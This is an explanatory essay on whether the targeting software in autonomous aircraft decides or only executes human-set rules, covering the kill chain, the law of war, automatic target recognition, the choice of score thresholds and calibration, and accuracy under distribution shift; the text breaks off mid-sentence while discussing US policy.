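# Target Identification in Autonomous Aircraft: Does the Software Decide or Only Execute Rules?

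## The steps of an air attack and the rules that govern it

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages (uses a weapon against) targets without further human intervention. A few have been in service for decades, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which fires at incoming missiles by itself. Newer aircraft carry cameras and software that recognise many more kinds of object. Governments have argued for over a decade about how to regulate autonomous weapons, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the treaty's expert group, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), adopted a report on 4 September 2026.

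People disagree about how to describe what targeting software does, as well as how to regulate it. Some hold that the software makes a decision when it picks something to attack. Others hold that it carries out a decision people made earlier, when they wrote the rules and launched the aircraft. One case introduces most of the terms needed to compare these views.

A commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to destroy a mobile missile launcher, a truck that fires missiles and can drive off within minutes. A satellite picture taken that morning showed it on a track outside a village. When the aircraft arrives, the launcher is still there, but half a dozen civilians nobody knew about at takeoff are standing beside it.

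### From finding the launcher to attacking it

Air forces break an attack on a target like this into a sequence of steps that officers call the "kill chain". The standard list, in the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, has six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) recounts how "engage" and "assess" were added later. The six-step list includes identification in "fix" and approval in "target". The dispute is largely about identification and approval, so a list with eight steps is more useful here.

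| Step | What a pilot or crew does | What software may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Scans radar and video for anything that might be the launcher | Flags objects that stand out from the background |
| Fix | Points the camera at the object and works out where it is | Computes the position from sensor data |
| Track | Keeps the object in view | Follows it from one image to the next |
| Identify | Compares it with briefing pictures; asks intelligence staff whose it is | Assigns it to a class, such as "missile launcher", with a score |
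| Select | Picks this object, out of those in view, as the one to attack | Ranks the objects and takes the top one |
| Authorise | Asks a commander for clearance, or uses authority the commander has already given | Checks conditions that people set before launch: area, time, class, score |
| Release | Presses the release button | Sends the same signal |
| Assess | Looks at the result and reports it | Compares images from before and after |

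The steps do not always run in order. If the launcher drives under trees and the crew loses track of it, they have to go back to fixing it and perhaps to finding it, because the truck that comes out the other side may be a different one.

Identification is harder than it looks in the table. The US Air Force distinguishes three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent. Automatic target recognition, the software that assigns a sensed object to a class, mostly addresses the second. It compares the object with a target profile (a stored description or a learned model), scores the match, and declares a target if the score passes a threshold. If both armies use the same type of missile launcher, a high score for "missile launcher" doesn't show whose it is. The software also won't detect people standing next to the launcher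 unless engineers built it to look for them.

Staff officers would normally think about those people during authorisation. In US practice they check the expected harm to civilians, the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot) and a list of places nobody may strike, and this can take longer than any other step. For a target planned in advance, whoever operates the weapon normally has authority to engage. For one that turns up during the day, a controller may have to clear the crew first, or a commander may hand authority to the crew along with criteria they must meet before release. This last practice matters for the argument because a program can also apply such criteria, provided its sensors can measure them.

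The faster an attack proceeds, the less time there is to check the target again. According to the doctrine, when the aircraft that finds a target can also attack it, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the attack may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. This is already true of crewed and remotely piloted aircraft. Moving all the steps on board removes any remaining pauses unless someone deliberately restores them.

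Detecting, classifying and identifying produce claims that are true or false, for example that there is an object on the track, that it is a launcher, and that it belongs to the enemy. Selecting and engaging are different, because a person can be right that the object is an enemy launcher and still be wrong to attack it.

Official vocabulary does not separate identification from selection very well. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", so selecting a target means identifying it in order to engage it. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, instead puts locating and identifying an object under "selection" and judging whether it is a viable target under "engagement". In a comment on NATO's targeting doctrine, published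 by the alliance (2016), Italy put positive identification in the "fix" step for targets that emerge during operations.

In Geneva, the chair's 2025 draft described weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* listed whether to add "identify" among the week's most debated questions. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had all three verbs, and the September 2026 report kept them. Adding a verb can only narrow the description, because a weapon must then do all three things to fall under it. But according to the UN transcript, the chair told delegates that a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if people give it a class of targets and it works out which objects within that class to attack.

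### Who can intervene, and when

There are three usual arrangements for dividing the steps between people and software.

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each attack. The aircraft finds a launcher, shows the operator a picture with a box drawn around it, and waits for approval. The Pentagon calls this a semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find and track potential targets, prioritize selected targets, time the shot, and steer the missile.

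Alternatively, a person supervises, and the aircraft attacks the launcher unless the operator stops it. The value of this supervision depends on how long the operator has to intervene. *Warfare* points out that Phalanx and Israel's rocket-defence system, Iron Dome, may both allow human control, but that no person can monitor and react at anything like the machines' speed.

In other attacks, the operator sets an area, a period and a class of target before launch, and nobody intervenes afterwards. The aircraft then selects and strikes targets within those limits. According to Anews, the operator may therefore not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

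Many writers call these human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. The labels are useful, but they are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out. They also don't exactly match the official categories. The Pentagon classes the supervised arrangement as an autonomous weapon because the system can select and engage targets without further input, while *Warfare* calls the same arrangement semi-autonomous.

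Whether a person approved an attack or merely launched it depends on how specific the order was. "Destroy the launcher on this track" identifies an individual target. "Destroy any launcher of this model in this valley" identifies a type, and the US Department of Defense expressly states that a type, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group". An order of the first kind can also become one of the second during the flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether an operator has selected those tanks. The same problem can arise with a single launcher. If it has left and the aircraft is about to hit a similar one two kilometres away, the commander arguably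 did not choose that target.

One aircraft can fly under more than one of these arrangements. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising, but Just Security notes that its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon long before that definition existed. The arrangement therefore depends on orders and settings as much as on hardware, and outsiders often cannot tell which one was in force. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India reports that a New York Times investigation reconstructed the attack from the wreckage and found that operators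 had directed the drone towards the station, where software then appeared to choose the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks.

US policy on this is changing. Bloomberg reporters saw an unpublished targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, under which a human starts an action today. The doctrine also anticipates systems in which AI starts the action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current systems. The White House has also ordered a revision of the 2023 directive, so its definitions may not last.

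### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law applies to the attack on the launcher under all three arrangements. Its main text is Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. (The United States never ratified it, but holds its own forces to versions of the same three rules.)

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 states it as a basic rule, and Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The launcher is plainly a military objective, but the people beside it do not become targets by standing there.

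Proportionality concerns the harm that an attack on the launcher would do to those people. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage. Destroying a loaded launcher about to fire on a city brings a much greater advantage than destroying an empty one heading for repair, but the two look much the same from above. The test concerns what the attacker expected, given the information available, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

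Article 57 sets out the precautions attackers must take. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods with the aim of avoiding or at least minimising civilian harm. For the launcher, this might mean using a smaller warhead, approaching from a different angle, or waiting ten minutes to see whether the people leave. Attackers must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules. Further rules apply if the civilians are at the launcher as human shields.

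Article 57 places several of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The drafters in the 1970s had people in mind. The text does not settle whether a person who launches the aircraft at noon has "decided upon" the attack it makes at one o'clock on a vehicle that person never saw.

The 2026 expert report also leaves open whether a well-drafted launch order provides enough human control. The experts agreed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but also that people may exercise control indirectly, through measures they take before the weapon is used. This wording fits the view that such an order is enough, but also the view that it rarely is. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that pressed for changes to the text, and that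 the final version omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In November, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years and left open whether any new rules will be binding.

In a working paper for the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed firmer limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, unlike a school that soldiers have moved into. A missile launcher would pass that test, and would be a fairly easy case for software if no civilians were present.

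### Three senses of "decide"

People who argue over whether the aircraft decides are often using the word differently.

In the weakest sense, to decide is to choose among options by some process, as a chess program does when it picks a move. The aircraft's software decides in this sense, because it follows a procedure that ends in one of several options (attack, keep looking, or return home). But a thermostat arguably does too, so we concede very little by saying that the software decides.

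Deciding, in a more demanding sense, means choosing for reasons one understands. A pilot who holds fire because the people by the launcher would die knows what dying is, can explain the choice afterwards, and might respond to something no briefing mentioned, such as a child waving at the aircraft. Software that holds fire because it has counted more person-shaped objects than its limit allows behaves the same way here. People disagree about whether anything in the software amounts to understanding, and about whether that matters if the behaviour is the same.

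Deciding can also mean being the one who is accountable for the choice. A commander who signs a strike order without reading it has decided in this sense, and a court can try the commander for it, but trying the aircraft would serve no useful purpose. *Warfare* points out that a machine has no *mens rea* (a guilty mind, in criminal law), so it makes more sense to blame the person who chose to use it. It adds that blaming that person can seem unfair if the machine does something unpredictable.

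It is easy to move between these senses without noticing. *Warfare* says Iron Dome has to "decide" from an object's speed and direction whether it is a viable target, and elsewhere maintains that only tools wielded by operators exist today. The two remarks are consistent if the first uses the thin sense and the second is about who is accountable. But two people who each relied on a different remark could disagree about the launcher while agreeing on every fact of the strike.

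Even once the word is clear, three questions about the launcher remain in dispute. If the order was to attack whatever the software recognises as a launcher, does recognising one amount to deciding to attack it? Can rules that people wrote before take-off handle the presence of civilians nobody foresaw? And can the aircraft abort the attack if its sensors detect those civilians in time?

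## How software recognises a target

Automatic target recognition software takes measurements from a sensor and produces a label and a number, such as "missile launcher, 0.91". Whether that output is already a decision depends partly on how the software produces it and who fixed the steps beforehand. The steps are much the same for camera images and radar, but radar is the clearer example because its engineers traditionally built each step separately.

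### From a radar echo to a declared target

Suppose the aircraft looking for the launcher carries a synthetic aperture radar. The radar sends out pulses as the aircraft flies, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through cloud, but the picture looks little like a photograph. Metal corners show up as bright dots, flat surfaces may send almost nothing back, and the same vehicle can look quite different when it turns.

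Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classic way of processing such pictures to a 1993 design from Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre. The software first throws out ground that obviously holds no target, then separates likely targets from natural clutter, and finally assigns a type. In more detail, and with invented numbers, the launcher goes through seven steps:

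1. Detection: the software compares each patch of the picture with the ground around it and keeps the patches that stand out.
2. Segmentation: it works out which pixels belong to the object and which belong to its shadow or to the track.
3. Feature extraction: it reduces those pixels to a few measurements, such as length, width and the positions of the brightest dots.
4. Comparison: it checks the measurements against the target profile of every class it knows.
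5. Score: it gives each class a number for how well the measurements fit, say 0.91 for "missile launcher", 0.06 for "fuel tanker" and 0.03 for everything else.
6. Threshold: it checks whether the best score is above a limit, say 0.85.
7. Declaration: it reports a missile launcher at that position.

Early mistakes carry over into later steps. If a tanker is parked right against the launcher, segmentation may treat the two as one long object that fits no profile. An object that detection throws out never reaches the comparison. A rule that ignores anything smaller than a car will therefore remove the civilians beside the launcher along with rocks and bushes.

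What happens after the software declares a target depends on the system. The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, its computer-vision models mark potential targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. An autonomous weapon would pass the same kind of output straight to the software that selects and engages targets.

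### Where the target profile comes from

Engineers have three main ways to produce a target profile, and these differ in how much of the matching rule any person wrote.

The simplest method is to look the target up in a library. When an aircraft's antennas pick up a radar transmission, software can measure its frequency, the length of its pulses and the gaps between them, and search for a known radar with similar values. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the F-35 fighter relies on a built-in library of this kind to identify air-defence radars. People maintain the library, and according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026), the US Air Force sends data on emissions from around the world to analysts at its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, then sends updated files back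 to the aircraft. An update can take months for older aircraft, but only hours for a growing number of systems. Image templates work similarly. The software stores pictures of a launcher from many angles and measures how closely a new picture matches each one.

With a library, people wrote the rule fairly literally. Analysts chose which signals belong to which radar, engineers chose how close a match must be, and anyone with access can trace an identification back to an entry. But a library contains only what somebody has recorded. Trevithick describes a problem F-35 crews had while patrolling NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their wing commander said they knew from intelligence that they were looking at an SA-20, a Russian air-defence system, but the jet did not identify it, possibly because the SA-20's radar was using a mode reserved for wartime. The jet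 did flag the object, and staff then updated the jet's data.

Model-based recognition uses calculated radar images instead of recorded ones. Engineers describe the launcher's shape and materials, and how radar waves bounce off them. The software starts with a candidate vehicle type and orientation, calculates the image they would produce, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the candidate until the match stops improving. This can cover angles that nobody has recorded. People wrote the geometry and the physics, but no one has looked at most of the images that the software calculates from them. A launcher with its missile raised, or with a crane bolted to the back, may match poorly unless the engineers allowed for it.

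A neural network gets its profile from examples. It is a long chain of multiplications and additions, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, engineers feed it a picture with a known label, a program measures how far the network's answer is from the label, and the program then nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole collection of pictures many times. Segmentation, feature extraction and comparison often merge into this one calculation. (Engineers can also train networks to choose manoeuvres and attacks, but a network of the kind described here only produces labels.)

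People choose the pictures, the labels, the list of classes and the measure of error for such a network, and the training procedure then sets the weights. Nobody specifies what distinguishes a launcher from a tanker, so the network may rely on regularities that nobody intended. More than half of the research on radar recognition still uses MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s with 14,557 pictures of ten vehicle types standing on grass. Networks now score nearly 99% on its standard test. But *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vehicles in these pictures correlate with their backgrounds, so a network may be identifying some vehicles from the grass around them.

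The three methods overlap in practice. Zhou and colleagues describe how modern networks incorporate older physical models, and one aircraft may use a library for radar signals and a network for video. The differences still matter when judging the claim that targeting software only executes rules people wrote. That claim is plainly true of a library entry, but it is true of a neural network only if choosing the training examples counts as writing the rule.

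### Choosing the threshold

Whichever method produces the score, someone has to set the threshold. In a hypothetical example, a valley contains 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers, and the same recogniser can run with either of two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of launchers it catches | 95% | 80% |
| Share of other vehicles it wrongly flags | 2% | 0.1% |
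| Launchers declared, out of 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Other vehicles declared, out of 990 | 19.8 | 1 |
| Total declarations | about 29 | about 9 |
| Share of declarations that are launchers | about 32% | about 89% |
| Launchers missed | 0.5 | 2 |

(These are averages over many such valleys, which is why half a launcher can go missing.)

With the looser threshold, the recogniser is right about 95% of launchers and 98% of everything else, and yet two out of three of its declarations are wrong. The reason is that 2% of 990 is a bigger number than 95% of 10. If *b* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *c* the share of launchers caught and *f* the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged, then

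share of declarations that are correct = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here that gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or about 32%. The result depends heavily on *b*, the proportion of vehicles in the valley that are launchers. If 100 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same recogniser with the same threshold would be right in about 84% of its declarations. If there were only one launcher, it would be right in fewer than 5%. So a manufacturer cannot say how often a recogniser's declarations will be correct without assuming how common targets will be where people use it.

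Making the software look twice can reduce mistakes, but the errors on the two looks are usually not independent. A lorry that resembles a launcher on the first look will probably resemble one on the second. If the errors were independent, an ordinary lorry would pass both looks only 0.04% of the time, and about 96% of declarations would be correct even with the looser threshold. Using a different kind of sensor for the second look helps more than using the same one twice, because a lorry shaped like a launcher may still have a different heat pattern.

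Testing can measure how many launchers and how many lorries a recogniser flags at each threshold, but it can't determine which threshold to use. An engineer who leaves the setting at its default is still choosing one, perhaps without noticing. The stricter threshold avoids about 19 wrong declarations but misses about 1.5 more launchers. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the declarations are used. If an analyst checks every declaration, 20 false alarms take up some of the analyst's time, but if the aircraft attacks whatever it declares, 20 drivers could die.

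Decision theory gives a threshold for attacking. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a launcher, *W* the loss from attacking something else, and *M* the loss from letting a launcher go. Attacking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W* and holding fire has an expected loss of *pM*, so attacking has the lower expected loss only when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). Someone who thinks a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed launcher should require *p* to be above 0.9. The law of war doesn't set a ratio of *W* to *M*, and the formula works only if *p* is a real probability, which a recogniser's score usually isn't.

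### Why a score of 0.9 may not mean 90%

Engineers call a recogniser calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example that about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The way a typical network computes its scores does not guarantee calibration.

The last layer of the network gives each class a raw number of any size. A function called softmax then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the raw numbers for launcher, tanker and tank are 3, 1 and 0, the launcher's score is about 0.84. Doubling all three raw numbers raises its score to about 0.98. The network still ranks the classes in the same order, so it makes the same mistakes with higher scores. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) illustrates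 this with a network that judged whether a picture contained a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1, and had to be moved towards the middle to match how often a vehicle was present.

Softmax scores must add up to 1, which also causes trouble with objects that belong to none of the classes. If a network is trained only on launchers, tankers and tanks, it has to divide the total score for a combine harvester among those three. Engineers can add a "none of these" class, but they then have to find examples of everything that might belong in it.

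Engineers can often calibrate the scores by running the recogniser on pictures whose correct labels they know and measuring how often it is right at each score. But *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the traditional methods rely on labelled data, which nobody has for a place the aircraft has just reached. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* adds that calibration often breaks down in new conditions, and that the damage can vary from one class of object to another. A commander who approved a threshold of 0.9 based on last year's trials may therefore be getting a different error rate from the one he or she agreed to.

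Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above. As Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence stayed at about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. He gave no sample size, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the test can't show which change caused the drop in accuracy.

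### How much accuracy falls in new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those it operates in. Liu and colleagues measured its effects with far more data than Simpson described. They used a radar on a drone to take 194,324 pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland and two kinds of open ground. They trained ten recognition methods on some of the pictures and tested them on others, changing one condition at a time.

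| What changed between training and test | Best result of the ten methods | Result of the method that did best with no change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Angle looking down (15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test) | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Surroundings (open ground in training, the rest in the test) | 33.6% | 19.5% |
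| Side of the vehicle facing the radar (a 60° range in training, the other 300° in the test) | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Changing the radar's own settings did fairly little harm, whereas a new angle or new surroundings removed more than half of the accuracy. In woodland, the method that had scored 96.4% got 2.7%, about the same as guessing at random among 40 types. Smaller training sets alone do not explain these losses. These tests did use fewer training pictures than the test with no change, but the polarisation test and the downward-angle test both used 24,361, and their best results were 84.6% and 43.1%.

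These figures may not predict how well a real weapon would recognise targets. Telling 40 makes of car, bus and lorry apart is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry. An air force would also train the software on pictures from every angle it could, and the first row shows how well this can work. But those pictures are hard to get, because no one can photograph another country's newest launcher from all sides the way a car company can photograph pedestrians.

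Concealment is a form of distribution shift that an opponent creates on purpose. At TNO, a Dutch research institute, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles covering seven of those types. Performance fell substantially. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground and the vehicles remained clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. The researchers then used image-generating AI to add camouflage to copies of the training photographs. This raised the detector's score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, on a 100-point scale that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The gain for multi-spectral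 camouflage was only 4.4 points, even after they had adapted the image generator with real examples.

This suggests that engineers can recover part of the loss when they know what to expect. But the synthetic pictures imitated the same three kinds of camouflage that appeared in the test, so the experiment did not test camouflage that engineers had not anticipated.

Extra training can also improve accuracy on clear pictures, the result buyers are most likely to see, without improving it much on obscured ones. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) started with a network that had learned from captioned internet pictures and retrained its final layer on 18 types of military vehicle. Accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. They also tested the network on pictures covered with increasing amounts of artificial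 snow. Averaged over all amounts of snow, the share of its clear-picture accuracy that the network kept fell from 54% before retraining to 36% after it. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after it, a gain of about two percentage points, compared with 32 on clear pictures. The team ran each test only once, and the artificial snow was a crude imitation made of grey dots.

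Few accuracy figures are available for systems in use. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy dropped below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These numbers may well be out of date, but the pattern resembles the one in the published tests.

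Decoys cause a different kind of error, in which every step works as the software's engineers intended. A dummy launcher with the right outline fits the target profile, so the software gives it a high score. Lowering the error rate on real vehicles does not solve this. The recogniser needs to measure something else that differs between the dummy and the real launcher, and the side that builds the dummies will try to remove that difference too.

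### The F-35 test of February 2026

Most testing of military recognition software is secret, but Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the F-35, announced in February that it had flown the jet with an AI model that identifies the sources of radio emissions. The company flew the test, part of a project called Overwatch, from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. It claimed that this was the first time a tactical AI model had put an independent identification on a pilot's display in flight, and that the model had resolved ambiguities among emitters. The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) explains that these emitters are radars or communications systems, so the model was working on the same kind of signal that the jet's library covers.

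After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes to recognise the new class, and loaded it for the next flight. A spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot had seen the existing system's identification alongside the new one. The company paid for the work with its own money, according to Breaking Defense.

Lockheed Martin did not publish the model's accuracy, the number of emitters, or how often the model disagreed with the existing system and which was right. Trevithick notes that the total time needed to take the data off the jet and load an update is also unknown. The Aviationist points out that the range next to Nellis has equipment that imitates air-defence radars. If the test used it, the testers controlled the signals the model received, which would be a sensible way to begin but would reveal little about its performance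 against a radar in an unfamiliar mode. The announcement therefore shows that the software can run aboard the jet and produce an answer in flight, but not how good the answers are. One reason for doubt, mentioned in Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026), is that good training data is scarce because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do.

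The retraining is more relevant to the question of who sets the rule. When the 350th Wing updates a library, analysts study a signal and the Air Force issues a new file. In the Overwatch test, a tool applied the labels and a training run changed the model, all between two flights. Engineers started both processes and could presumably have rejected the result, but the company did not say what checks they made. Faster updates leave less time to find out what the new version does differently.

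No software in this test chose anything to attack. The pilot remained entirely responsible for the final decision, as The Jerusalem Post reported.

### What a correct label leaves open

Suppose all of this works, and the aircraft above the village correctly declares a missile launcher with a well-calibrated score of 0.99. The score would be the same if the six civilians were not there. Some systems withhold a declaration when the score is low, but this would not protect the civilians, because the launcher's score is high.

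Other equipment can fill some of the gaps. *Autonomous UAS* (Palmer, 2010), a paper by a US Air Force major, describes how aircraft check a possible enemy by sending a coded signal that friendly aircraft can answer, and how they can compare its position with the reported positions of their own forces. A check like this helps establish whose launcher it is. Engineers could also add a second recogniser that detects people.

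Even then, software that detects six people has not established who they are. Palmer thought software could eventually recognise tanks and radars, but called it unrealistic to expect it to distinguish civilians from insurgents. He noted that many robotics researchers disagreed. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2010, but a farmer and a fighter may wear the same clothes, and the difference between them can be what they did an hour ago or are about to do, which a sharper image does not show.

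Correctly labelling a launcher does not show whether attacking it now would be lawful. A recogniser can supply some of the facts needed to assess proportionality and precautions, such as the number of people present and their distance from the launcher. Someone must still decide, before take-off or during the flight, what the aircraft should do if it counts six people there.

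## The view that software executes rules and people decide

On one view, people always make the decision about the six civilians, and they have finished making it by the time the software runs. Designers set the target profile and the threshold, and a commander sets the area, the period and the permitted targets. When the aircraft reaches the village, it only checks whether their conditions are met there. If it attacks the launcher with civilians beside it, it does so because somebody wrote a rule that allowed this or forgot to write one that forbade it.

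### The comparison with a cruise missile

The journalist Dave Majumdar (2014), in *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, compared an autonomous aircraft with a Tomahawk cruise missile. A Tomahawk has wings and a jet engine, so it is arguably a small uncrewed aircraft on a one-way trip. In the comparison, a destroyer in the western Pacific receives orders to hit a fixed target, such as a bunker. The crew programs the target into the missile and launches it, and the missile flies there by itself. An uncrewed aircraft given the same location, and told which weapon to use, would also fly there by itself and drop a guided bomb. Majumdar saw no real difference in practice, except that the aircraft can make a second pass, go on to another target or fly home to be rearmed.

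Hardly anyone would say that a Tomahawk missile decides to destroy a bunker. If an autonomous aircraft does the same job on the same instructions, it seems odd to say that the aircraft decides.

The bunker is an easy case because the crew chose it. A mobile launcher is harder, and Majumdar gave the similar example of a Russian-made S-400 air-defence battery appearing unexpectedly during a mission. He pointed out that the pilot of an F-22 or F-35 already depends on the aircraft's computer, even where people assume that the pilot would use judgement. The computer combines data from the radar and other sensors into a track and labels it hostile, friendly or unknown. In long-range air combat the pilot has no other way to identify the contact, so letting the system fire by itself would be a very small technical step. Majumdar thought ground targets were somewhat more difficult because of camouflage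 and errors in locating them, but he expected that combining sensors would overcome these problems.

This point about avionics supports the view less than it seems to. If the pilot adds so little, the step that matters already happens in the software, and Majumdar wrote that the computer determines that a contact is hostile. A supporter of the view can answer that "hostile" is a factual label and that people supplied the rule about shooting at hostile tracks. Pilots also don't always depend so heavily on their avionics. The F-35 crews on NATO's eastern flank knew from intelligence that they were looking at an SA-20, although their jet did not identify it.

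The older weapons below fall between the bunker and the launcher. Two of the examples, Tacit Rainbow and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, come from Majumdar's article, and neither entered service.

| Weapon | What people fix before launch | What the software works out in flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomahawk against a bunker | The individual target and its position | The way there |
| Uncrewed aircraft against the same bunker | The individual target, its position and the weapon to use | The way there and the moment of release |
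| Tacit Rainbow, a US anti-radar missile cancelled in 1991 | An area to circle over, and what counts as an enemy radar | Which radar to hit, once one transmits |
| Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small US missile demonstrator | An area, stored signatures and an order of priority | Which objects match, which of them ranks highest, and which warhead setting suits it |
| Aircraft with a neural network, looking for launchers | An area, a period, a class, a threshold and the training examples | Which objects belong to the class, and which of them to attack |

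The software handles a little more in each row, but it is hard to point to a row where it stops executing instructions and begins deciding. This is probably the best argument for the view. Anyone who says the last aircraft decides should be able to say what it does that the Tomahawk doesn't, other than more of the same.

Still, small steps can add up to a large difference. In the first row, the crew can name the object the missile will hit, but in the last row nobody can. Majumdar also departed from the view's vocabulary, writing of an aircraft that could "make the decision to release weapons" without asking anyone, and of earlier weapons that attacked at their own discretion. He wanted the first such aircraft to attack only fixed or obviously military targets and to stay out of counter-insurgency, so he took the comparison to support a fairly limited use of them.

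### Why the law binds people and not weapons

The view also has a legal form in section 6.5.9 of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which states that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, and that a weapon, being an object, cannot have obligations. On this reading, the law requires the person using the aircraft to hold back if the expected harm is excessive. It doesn't require the aircraft to establish that the launcher is a military objective, or to weigh its destruction against the lives of six civilians. The manual adds that when a weapon does more by itself, the person using it may need to take more precautions, such as monitoring it or setting it to switch off after a certain time.

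Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, defended a similar position in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that people can still be responsible for an engagement in which no human takes part, because people program the weapon and send it out. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing.

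This position can be strict in practice. A commander who launches at noon has to judge at noon what will be near the launcher at one o'clock. That may be possible for a desert track at night, but probably not for a village on market day. When it isn't possible, the commander must tighten the limits or not launch.

But the legal argument shows only who is accountable for a choice, which is just one sense of "decide". The law puts duties on a police dog's handler and none on the dog, yet the dog still picks whom to chase. The software could likewise choose in the limited sense that a chess program chooses a move.

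### How US policy expresses the view

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its central requirement, which the 2023 version keeps, is that designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

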